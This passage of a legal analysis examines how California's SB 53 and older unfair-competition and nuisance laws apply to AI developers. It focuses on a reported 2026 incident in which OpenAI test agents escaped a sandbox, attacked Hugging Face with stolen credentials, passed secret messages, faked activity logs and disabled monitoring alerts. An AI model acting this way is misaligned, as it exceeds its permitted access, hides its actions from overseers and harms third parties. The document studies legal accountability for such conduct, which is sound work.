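To prove a false-statement violation, the state must show that the developer made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management of that risk. Large developers are also liable for such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. A late amendment exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A California Assembly committee listed this amendment among the changes made for the bill's opponents.

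Both conditions, good faith and reasonableness, must hold. An executive who sincerely believes a model is safe but has not looked at the test results may be acting in good faith without being reasonable, while one who repeats a plausible claim knowing it to be false is not acting in good faith. The statute does not specify which side must prove these things. If the state bears the burden, it will need internal emails or witnesses to show what the speaker knew.

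The exception covers only statements. A developer that breaks its framework through an honest mistake has still violated the act, even if the exception covers its public statement that it was complying.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

A February 2026 dispute over an OpenAI coding model shows how much can depend on a framework's wording. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels and sets safeguards for each. In the framework, OpenAI says it will not release a model rated "High" in any risk area until safeguards are in place (Fortune, 2026). The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the model was the first OpenAI had treated as High in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out.

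The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards its framework required against misalignment, in which a model deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

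OpenAI also said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy. It based this on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI's own system card would give an attorney general some useful evidence. It records that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI also applied safeguards for cybersecurity because it could not rule out the danger, whereas for autonomy it accepted tests that had failed to demonstrate the capability. This evidence does not settle what the framework required. If OpenAI's reading is right and the model lacked the necessary autonomy, there was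 no breach. If the reading is wrong but was reasonable and sincere, the good-faith exception would protect the company's statements about compliance, but not the release itself.

The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (Nolan, 2026) returned to the dispute in July and reported no outcome. By then critics were asking whether newer OpenAI models had reached "Critical", the highest level in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had said it would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The wording again left room for argument, because the threshold refers to previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels". Any commitments in the Preparedness Framework that form part of OpenAI's SB 53 framework are enforceable in California, even though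 OpenAI chose its contents and Nolan describes it as voluntary.

### The incentive to promise less

Companies have the strongest incentive to keep a framework's commitments few and vague where a breach would be easy to prove. A commitment to stop development at a measurable threshold is especially risky for a company because an outsider can tell when it has been broken. The Future of Life Institute found a retreat from pause commitments, which is consistent with this explanation but isn't proof of it, because competition gives companies the same incentive even without SB 53.

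Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, remarked to Nolan on "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". A company can adopt any plan it chooses and change it as needed, so long as the company is honest and follows the current version.

A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, and the ban on misleading statements applies to the justification. Publication exposes the developer to criticism, but the deadline runs from the change, so the developer can loosen a commitment and release a model under the new rule before explaining either.

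Supporters also argue that the act makes competition fairer. A press release from the California Senate describes SB 53 as codifying the industry's voluntary commitments "to establish a level playing field". A company that keeps an expensive commitment can worry less about rivals that make the same commitment and ignore it, though it still has to worry about rivals that never made it.

The ten compulsory topics set a minimum for what a framework contains, but the legislature's earlier language would have set a higher one. According to GovBuddy, a previous version of the bill required a protocol describing the company's testing procedures "in specific detail". The legislature replaced this with a duty to describe how the company approaches each topic. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice face more pressure because, according to METR, they must explain in their frameworks how they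 decide whether a risk is acceptable and share the frameworks with the European AI Office. A developer that wants one framework for both places therefore has a reason to write a fuller document than California requires.

SB 1047 dealt with the problem more directly by making a weak protocol evidence of carelessness in itself, but it would have been a much less predictable law. SB 53 gives companies clearer notice of what they can be sued for, and lets them decide much of it themselves.

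### Where the evidence comes from

Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have obtained unredacted copies of the protocol and the audit report on request. Developers would have had to keep both for as long as the model remained available, plus five years. The auditor would have had to identify any non-compliance and assess the developer's internal controls.

The signed compliance statement would also have been useful in court, because after a disaster the state would already have had a named executive's account of what the company knew. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to assess the harms the model might cause and the risk that following the protocol would not prevent them. The officer also had to describe how they had verified compliance, including the materials they reviewed. The first statement was due within 30 days of release.

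SB 53 has no equivalent provision. A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions and keep the redacted text for five years, but no clause entitles the Attorney General to see that text on request.

Most of the information the state receives goes to the Office of Emergency Services, which may pass incident reports to other state agencies but does not have to. Only staff with a specific need to know may see summaries of internal-use risk, and the clause that allows the office to forward incident reports does not mention these summaries. The office must also publish a yearly account of the incidents it has reviewed, the first of which is due on January 1, 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). The figures will be anonymised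 and aggregated, so they may reveal a trend but will rarely help to prove a case against one company. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, concludes that California needs to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

From 2028, audits will give the Illinois Attorney General much more evidence. The auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and transparency-report rules, and explain any material deviation and the reasons for it. According to METR, the developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the auditor's report. The Attorney General also receives the redacted version and can ask for the full one. Developers may insist on security precautions during the audit, such as having auditors read sensitive material only on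 company premises. If a company uses one framework nationwide, a deviation that an Illinois auditor finds could also give California's Attorney General a lead for a lawsuit.

Elsewhere an attorney general has to rely on subpoenas for documents, and a company can contest those subpoenas in court. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, obvious targets would be the internal safeguards report that OpenAI summarised in its system card and the results of the autonomy tests. Employees can tell investigators which documents exist and whether a reported test took place.

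A state can also act to preserve evidence. In August 2026 fifteen attorneys general, none of them from a state with a frontier AI law, wrote to OpenAI about its models' intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), listed eleven categories of material to preserve, including internal complaints about safeguards, records of earlier intrusions and notes that an AI agent had apparently left for future versions of itself. Such a letter does not force a company to hand anything over, but it warns that a court may punish the company for destroying evidence, and it makes it harder to claim later that nobody knew the material mattered. The attorneys general drew their account largely from news reports, OpenAI's disclosure and a technical timeline that Hugging Face had published, not from any report required by law.

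### Why the Hugging Face incident fell outside SB 53

California said the July 2026 incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The act defines a "critical safety incident" in four ways.

| Type of incident in SB 53 | How it applies to the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
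| Harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk | An autonomous cyberattack, but no reported harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury | The models escaped, but no reported injury |
| A model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No injury needed, but deception of OpenAI is doubtful |

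The definition of deception contains an exception for behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exception applies only if the developer designed the evaluation to elicit deception. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking, and nobody had told the models to leave the test environment. KQED's report that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation therefore overstates the exception. The bigger obstacle for the state is that exploiting a software flaw is not obviously a "deceptive technique". Evidence that the models had hidden their activity from OpenAI's monitors would greatly strengthen the case for reporting.

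The legislature narrowed the definition late in the process. The Assembly committee's list of amendments includes limiting certain types of incident to those that actually result in harm. The definition in the act's whistleblower chapter, reproduced by FindLaw, is slightly broader because it also covers property damage resulting from unauthorised access to model weights. It would not have covered Hugging Face either, since it does not include property damage caused by a model that escapes.

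SB 1047's wording probably would have covered the incident. It required a report of any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in ways that included a model acting autonomously without a user's request or a critical failure of technical controls. OpenAI could still have argued that a break-in at one company did not demonstrably raise the risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The New York bill of June 2025 had a similar test. A spokesman for its Senate sponsor told the San Francisco Public Press that the test could include "events that haven't yet led to harm". New York later repealed the article that contained the test.

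Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong, but by September, according to Pho, he was arguing that Newsom should have signed the original bill. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". By then the public had learned of further intrusions by models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, which SB 53 had not covered either.

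In August, OpenAI itself asked for SB 53 to apply to models still in training or evaluation, and to cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The word "could" matters most because it would remove the need for actual harm. Extending the act to unreleased models would have achieved less by itself, because its definition of an incident is not limited to released models and its reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use.

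A smaller amendment would also have required OpenAI to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. The clause on loss of control could have covered "death, bodily injury, or unauthorized access to another person's computer system". Under that wording, a developer that caught an escaping model before it reached anyone else's computers would still not have had to report it, though SB 1047 might have required a report.

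## Suits under general law: unfair competition and public nuisance

California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require a report of the Hugging Face attack. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, still sued OpenAI over the attack under the 1933 Unfair Competition Law and the 1872 public nuisance statute. Neither law depends on how much compute was used to train a model or whether anyone died.

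### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack. The models ran as agents, meaning they worked through a long task without a person directing each step. The test environment (a "sandbox") should have kept them off the internet, but they exploited a software flaw and got out.

METR's investigation, as summarised by Mission Local, found that about 1,200 agents discovered a shared message board and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they reached Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. The attack lasted about two and a half days. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity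 failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were seeking the answers to the test they were taking, and that they had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications.

The public knows much more about what the agents did than about what OpenAI's staff knew. OpenAI limited METR and its partner, Redwood Research, to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. A lawsuit over careless testing and misleading promises depends mainly on what the staff knew and how well those safeguards worked.

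### What California alleges

Bonta filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. The defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, the for-profit OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1–100", placeholders that let the state add people or companies it identifies later.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, removed the protections it builds into public versions, and ran the models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that, for weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it did not learn that it had lost control until days after the attack, when Hugging Face told the company about it.

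The state also alleges that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) adds the allegation that OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. An agent can escape a test without entering anyone else's computer, so these were not necessarily all break-ins. The serious incidents that are known include one in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems, and others in which they reached foreign government databases that held sensitive health information.

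Bonta served an investigative subpoena on September 30. His office alleges that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of obstruction, but it is not a separate legal claim. If a company resists a subpoena, an attorney general can ask a court to enforce it. A lawsuit provides stronger tools, because the state can question employees under oath and ask the judge to order the company to produce documents.

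OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

There is good evidence that other companies have the same problem. In the week before Bonta sued, four nonprofits brought their own unfair-competition case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes an Anthropic model that submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and another that bypassed a paywall on Georgia's vote-count data. Johnson notes that METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems or prompt instructions to restrain models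 under test.

The point is weak as a legal defence, though. Prosecutors can rarely sue everyone, and courts reject a case as selective only if officials chose the target for a forbidden reason, such as race or protected speech. The argument could even help the state, because if every laboratory knew that agents escape, OpenAI will find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen the attack.

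### The Unfair Competition Law

Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", as well as misleading advertising. The state can win on any one of these grounds. It must prove its case on the ordinary civil standard, and OpenAI would have to prove any defence, such as that another law permits its conduct. A judge decides the case without a jury, even when the state seeks penalties, as the California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020).

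The state does not have to show that OpenAI meant to do wrong or that anyone lost money. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property, a requirement voters added in 2004. The nonprofits suing the five companies, unlike Bonta, must therefore show such a loss, and they cannot collect civil penalties.

The state can prove an unlawful practice by showing that a business practice broke another law. The most obvious candidate is California's computer-crime statute, but most of its offences require a person to access a computer "knowingly" and without permission. OpenAI would answer that nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing. It is unsettled whether information held by a company's AI agents counts as the company's own knowledge.

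SB 53 could also support an unfair competition claim. If the monitoring promise in the Preparedness Framework is part of OpenAI's published framework under SB 53, breaking it violates that act, and the Unfair Competition Law could add a further penalty. But the caption of Bonta's complaint cites only section 17200 and the nuisance statute, and the opening allegations do not mention SB 53. He requests the $2,500 penalties in the Unfair Competition Law, not SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million. One advantage of this approach is that the state can argue that OpenAI misled the public without first winning a dispute about what every clause of the framework required.

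California courts disagree about how to decide whether a business practice is unfair when the victims are members of the public rather than competitors. Some weigh the harm from the practice against its usefulness. Others require the practice to conflict with a policy found in a statute or constitutional provision. A third group uses the Federal Trade Commission's test, under which a practice is unfair if it causes consumers a substantial injury that they could not reasonably have avoided and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

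OpenAI can argue under any of these that testing dangerous models is useful, since developers need to find out what a model can do before releasing it. That argument only partly answers Bonta's complaint, which is about the insecure sandbox and the poor supervision. The state may have more difficulty showing substantial injury, because although Hugging Face's customers could not have prevented the attack, it reached only five of their datasets.

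Because "fraudulent" has an unusually broad meaning here, the state must show that a statement was likely to deceive ordinary members of its audience, but not that the speaker knew it was false or that anyone relied on it. Bonta has to establish what OpenAI told the public, what a reasonable reader would have understood, and how the facts differed.

This looks like his best claim, because OpenAI promised constant oversight and then learned of a two-and-a-half-day attack from the victim. OpenAI could reply that general promises about safety are opinions that nobody takes literally, that its technical documents were written for experts, or that its descriptions were accurate when it made them. *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) quotes an August statement in which OpenAI acknowledged that, without sufficient safeguards, its models can "find and exploit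 security weaknesses across multiple computer systems". The state could use that admission, but California's rules of evidence would bar it from using OpenAI's new safeguards to prove that the old ones were careless. The rule exists so that companies are not afraid to make repairs.

It is harder to show that the gap between 80 incidents and 27 is a violation. Silence is usually deceptive under this law only if it contradicts what the company has told people or leaves out a fact the company had a duty to disclose. The omission matters a great deal if OpenAI presented the 27 as a full list. If it presented them as examples, the state needs another source for a duty to disclose the rest, and SB 53 may not supply one.

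OpenAI may also argue that SB 53 protects it. In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff cannot use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that another statute clearly permits. OpenAI could cite the Office of Emergency Services, which told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. But the court also distinguished between permitting conduct and merely failing to prohibit it. SB 53 does not authorise an incident by leaving it off the list of those that must be reported, and it expressly preserves other remedies.

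### Why the number of violations decides the penalty

Section 17206 sets a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. Bonta is asking for it from each of the two named defendants, so the maximum is:

number of violations × 2 × $2,500

The court must impose some penalty for every violation it finds. In choosing the amount it considers matters such as the seriousness, persistence and wilfulness of the misconduct and the defendant's wealth. The statute does not define a violation, and the result varies enormously with the unit:

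| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum against both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each calendar day of the attack | 3 | $15,000 |
| Each loss of control during testing | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each action the agents took in the attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each Californian who received a misleading statement, supposing there were 1 million | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

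Headwaters Wire reports that the figure of 17,600 actions comes from the complaint. The figure of one million Californians is an assumption for the arithmetic. Under the older law, 200 violations by both defendants would match SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation, so OpenAI would pay less under the older law if the court counted only losses of control.

Counting agents or their actions would be new, and OpenAI would have a good argument against it. The law penalises business practices, and the practice here was OpenAI's decision to run unsafe tests, which it did not make 17,600 times. Counting people is much better established. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted the customers the sellers had deceived, not the separate lies. Courts have used other units when they suited the facts. In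 *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), a case about misleading price comparisons on a website, the court counted days.

In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the state proved that the company had marketed pelvic mesh implants deceptively. The trial judge imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each communication, such as a brochure, for a total of about $344 million. An appeal court removed about $42 million because the state had not shown what sales representatives had told doctors in conversation, but upheld the remaining $302 million. Bonta would similarly need evidence of which statements reached which Californians, and how many. Web traffic and subscription records could provide it, which is another reason for him to want OpenAI's internal documents.

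A court is very unlikely to order $5 billion. Both the US and California constitutions forbid excessive fines, and in *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (2005) the California Supreme Court told judges to consider the defendant's culpability, the relation between harm and penalty, penalties under similar laws and the defendant's ability to pay. The judge can also choose a small amount per violation. At $10 per violation, the two defendants would together owe $20 million for a million deceived users, still 20 times SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

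### Public nuisance

Public nuisance began as a way to deal with blocked roads, polluted rivers and similar interference with things everyone uses. Section 3479 of California's Civil Code defines a nuisance to include anything injurious to health or any obstruction to the free use of property that interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. Under section 3480, a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or "any considerable number of persons" at the same time. Section 3494 allows an authorised public officer to have it removed, or "abated".

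The state must prove four things, again on the ordinary civil standard:

1. OpenAI created a harmful condition of the kind the statute describes, or helped to create it.
2. The condition interferes with a right that the public holds in common.
3. The interference is both substantial and unreasonable, in the sense that the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct.
4. OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in causing it.

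Where a nuisance results from a failure to take precautions, California courts generally also consider whether the defendant was careless. That brings back much of the duty of reasonable care that SB 1047 would have created and SB 53 left out. Bonta might have to show, for example, that a reasonable developer would have built a stronger sandbox before running these models.

OpenAI's simplest defence is that the attack ended in July, so there is nothing left to abate. The state therefore has to argue that the nuisance is a continuing danger, because OpenAI still trains and tests such models and they could escape again. Boone reports two pieces of evidence from the complaint. In early October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that models become harder to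 supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI would reply that a court needs more than a fear of future harm, and that its new safeguards have made another escape less likely.

The public right is the harder element to prove. Hugging Face's right to keep intruders off its servers is a private one, and courts have often held that many private injuries do not add up to an injury to a public right. Bonta argues that everyone who relies on a connected computer would otherwise have to bear the cost of protecting themselves against "AI companies' unsafe experiments". The comparison with a road is reasonable, since people also share the internet and cannot easily do without it. A court would still have to accept that a risk to many separate computers, most of which no agent has touched, interferes with a public right.

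### How courts have limited public nuisance

Since the 1990s, states and cities have brought nuisance claims against the makers of tobacco, guns, lead paint and opioids, and several appeal courts have rejected such claims. In 2008 the Rhode Island Supreme Court threw out a verdict against three lead-paint manufacturers. It held that the poisoned children's injuries were grave but private, that the state had not identified a public right, and that the companies no longer controlled the paint when it did the damage. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson for similar reasons. It was also concerned that nuisance law without firm limits could make a manufacturer indefinitely liable for almost any harmful product.

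A California appeal court rejected nuisance and unfair-competition claims in *In re Firearm Cases* (2005). Cities and counties had argued that gun companies sold their products in ways that helped criminals get them. The court found no evidence connecting any defendant's sales practices to a particular illegal purchase or shooting.

California courts have been more willing than others to accept public nuisance claims when the evidence is strong. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), an appeal court upheld nuisance liability against three companies because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for home use while knowing it was dangerous. The trial judge had ordered them to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to remove the hazard. The appeal court restricted the fund to houses built before 1951, and the companies later settled for $305 million.

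The state should find control and causation much easier to prove against OpenAI than against the makers of paint, guns and opioids. Those products did their harm after the maker had sold them, and usually through somebody else's decision. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on OpenAI's computers, in OpenAI's test, and no customer had chosen to misuse them. But the objection about public rights is as strong as it was in Rhode Island, and the damage so far is much smaller than the damage from lead paint.

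### Florida, the October suits and the fifteen-state letter

Florida sued OpenAI five months before California did, but its suit concerns ChatGPT rather than escaped agents. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1 in Highlands County, alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while the chatbot helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and collected children's data without parental oversight. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten claims: four for unfair or deceptive trade practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

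Florida's suit names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant alongside five OpenAI entities. An officer is not liable for a company's wrongs merely because of his position, so Florida alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production and approved or directed the deceptive conduct. Florida will need internal records or witnesses to prove this. If it succeeds, the case could affect other executives more than a corporate penalty would, because a $1 million penalty means much more to most individuals than to a company of OpenAI's size.

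Florida's trade-practices law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, four times California's figure. A company's violation counts as wilful even if it only should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The law does not apply to claims for personal injury or death. That may explain why Florida added negligence and product liability claims, which cover such harm.

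Florida's nuisance claim is weaker than California's. Florida asks the court to find that the marketing, sale and distribution of ChatGPT are themselves a public nuisance, according to EPIC, a privacy research and advocacy group. That is close to the theory the Oklahoma court rejected, in which a company sells a product and the harm comes from its use. However, OpenAI has more control over ChatGPT than a drug company has over a pill, because OpenAI runs the chatbot on computers it operates or rents and can change the model at any time.

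Eight more states sued OpenAI in October 2026, also over ChatGPT. According to Boone, the states allege that ChatGPT harmed children and deceived adults, including by giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

The letter that the fifteen attorneys general sent OpenAI in August told it to preserve evidence but did not begin a lawsuit. If they sue over Hugging Face, they will have to use consumer-protection and nuisance laws like these.

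### What the older laws reach

General law differs most clearly from SB 53 in covering ordinary harm. A false promise about cybersecurity can violate the Unfair Competition Law even if it is unrelated to catastrophic risk, and that law has no exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Nuisance law can apply to the unsafe test itself, whereas liability under SB 53 depends mainly on whether the company published, reported and followed what it was supposed to. The older laws also apply to developers with less than $500 million in revenue, whom SB 53's penalty clause does not cover.

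District attorneys and the lawyers for some large cities and counties, as well as the Attorney General, can bring unfair-competition cases for penalties. A developer could therefore be sued even if the Attorney General's office is too busy to sue.

SB 53 is still easier to apply than general law where its duties fit the facts. To penalise OpenAI for the July attack, Bonta must instead persuade a judge of his view on what the public understood, how a careful developer would have run the test, or whether the safety of other people's computers is a public right. He also had to wait for an attack, because the state would probably never have learned how poorly OpenAI was watching the agents if they had stayed inside the sandbox.

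## Court orders that stop or change a developer's conduct

A court can grant an injunction before anyone is hurt, whereas a penalty always comes after a violation. A rich company may also find it profitable to skip a promised test and pay SB 53's penalty. If a judge forbids the company to release the model until it has run the test, the company would have to disobey the order to keep that profit.

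### From motion to order

A lawsuit against a large company can take years to reach trial. An attorney general who cannot wait that long asks for a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case is pending. The attorney general's office files a motion with sworn statements and documents, the company replies with its own, and the judge holds a hearing, usually without live witnesses. In an emergency, a California judge can first grant a temporary restraining order, which normally lasts two or three weeks at most.

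California judges ordinarily consider how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial, and whether the plaintiff would suffer more without the order than the defendant would with it. A private plaintiff generally has to show a threatened harm that money could not repair. OpenAI relied on a similar idea in federal court, against a Hawaii man who wanted a judge to bar the company from operating in the state. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025), OpenAI argued that his allegations about potential future harm did not amount to an injury.

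Public officials have an easier test. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a dispute over a waste-disposal site, the California Supreme Court set out these steps:

1. The government shows that it will probably win, under a law that expressly provides for injunctions.
2. The court then presumes that refusing the order would harm the public more than granting it would harm the defendant.
3. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm.
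4. If it does, the court compares the actual harm on both sides and considers how certain the government is to win.

The Unfair Competition Law expressly authorises injunctions, even against a company that only "proposes to engage" in an unlawful practice. Attorney General Bonta should therefore benefit from the presumption on a claim under that law. It is less certain to apply to a public nuisance claim, because no legislature has declared an insecure AI test to be a nuisance.

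The presumption helps the state most when an order would cost the developer little. OpenAI would struggle to show grave harm from an order to have someone watch its monitoring alerts. An order to stop training its next model would probably cost OpenAI enough to rebut the presumption, and the state would then need evidence of how dangerous the training was.

Bonta's best claim, that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it monitored its agents, supports a fairly weak order. A judge who accepts it can order OpenAI to stop misleading people, but OpenAI could comply by withdrawing its promise about monitoring instead of improving the monitoring. To change how the company tests its models, Bonta probably has to win on unfairness, unlawfulness or nuisance, which are harder to prove.

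In California, an appeal automatically suspends an order that requires a defendant to take a new step, but normally not one that forbids conduct. The California Supreme Court reaffirmed this distinction in *Daly v. San Bernardino County Board of Supervisors* (2021). An order to build a monitoring system might therefore have no effect for a year or more while the developer appeals. An order forbidding tests without monitoring is more likely to stay in force, although courts consider an order's effect as well as its wording.

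### Abating a nuisance

An abatement order requires the defendant to remove the condition that threatens the public, or to pay for its removal, as the paint companies did in *ConAgra*. The money can only go towards removing the hazard, not towards compensating people for harm they have already suffered.

For an escaped AI agent, abatement could mean closing the route it used to leave the sandbox, cancelling any credentials it stole, and searching other people's computers, with their permission, for anything it left behind. OpenAI may have done much of this already. If so, the state has to show that the danger is likely to return, because courts do not grant injunctions merely to punish past conduct.

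### What happens if a developer disobeys

A person who wilfully disobeys a court order is in contempt of court. In California, each act of contempt carries at most a $1,000 fine and five days in jail, and the judge must find beyond reasonable doubt that the person knew about the order and was able to obey it. The Unfair Competition Law adds a civil penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A company that defied one order for a year would owe up to $2.19 million, which is about two hours of revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion annually.

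So a rich company could afford the fines, but it has more to fear from the judge's other powers. Officers who know about an injunction against their company must obey it too, and a judge can keep someone in jail until they comply if they refuse to do what an order requires. The judge can also appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes control of some of the company's property or operations. Florida's courts have more freedom in setting fines, because they can impose fines that grow until the defendant complies and can take the defendant's wealth into account.

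### Which laws authorise an order

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have let the Attorney General seek "injunctive or declaratory relief" for any violation. Declaratory relief is a ruling on what the law requires that doesn't order anyone to do anything. It would have suited a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what a safety framework meant.

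The bill's harm condition applied only to penalties, so a judge could have granted an injunction before any harm occurred. The duty to build in a full shutdown would have made an order easier to carry out. Developers would also have had to state in their protocols when they would use it, so a judge could have ordered a company to follow its own plan. But a shutdown could not have recalled a model that had been stolen or publicly released for download.

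SB 1047's ban on using unreasonably risky models exempted training and "reasonable evaluation". To stop a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, the state would have had to show that the evaluation was unreasonable, or rely on the separate cybersecurity and reasonable-care duties that applied before training.

The main penalty clauses of the three enacted laws provide only for money. An attorney general who wants an injunction can turn to an older statute:

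| Law | Statute that can supply an injunction | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Unfair Competition Law | The violation must be a business practice |
| RAISE Act | New York Executive Law, section 63(12) | The illegality must be repeated or persistent |
| SB 315 | Illinois Consumer Fraud and Deceptive Business Practices Act | The conduct must be deceptive or unfair |

California's Unfair Competition Law is the best fit for seeking such an order, because breaking almost any other law can count as an unlawful business practice under it. SB 53 allows only the Attorney General to sue for penalties, but that clause does not mention injunctions. A district attorney could therefore try to enforce SB 53 by seeking an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law. A developer would object that the legislature wanted only one enforcer, and no court has settled the question.

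New York's statute defines "repeated" to include conduct that affects more than one person, so a single false safety statement to the public might count as repeated. In Illinois, the attorney general could readily seek an order against such a statement, but might find it harder to show that a company had deceived anyone or treated them unfairly by missing its audit.

### The orders California and Florida want

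California Attorney General Rob Bonta asks for abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. In the complaint's opening allegations, he describes OpenAI's failure to secure and monitor its tests as a danger "that must be remedied", but accepts that AI can bring great benefits if companies develop it safely. An order based on these allegations would most naturally set conditions for testing. It would come at the end of the case unless Bonta separately moves for a preliminary injunction.

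Florida has asked for much more, and sooner. In June the Florida Attorney General sought permanent orders against misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and against collecting data from children under 13 without notice and parental consent. That complaint did not specifically ask the court to stop OpenAI from developing models. On September 28, Attorney General James Uthmeier moved for a temporary injunction, Florida's name for a preliminary one. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, lists the orders he wants. OpenAI would have to:

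- stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails;
- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT;
- stop collecting young children's data without parental consent and other safeguards;
- stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy;
- stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

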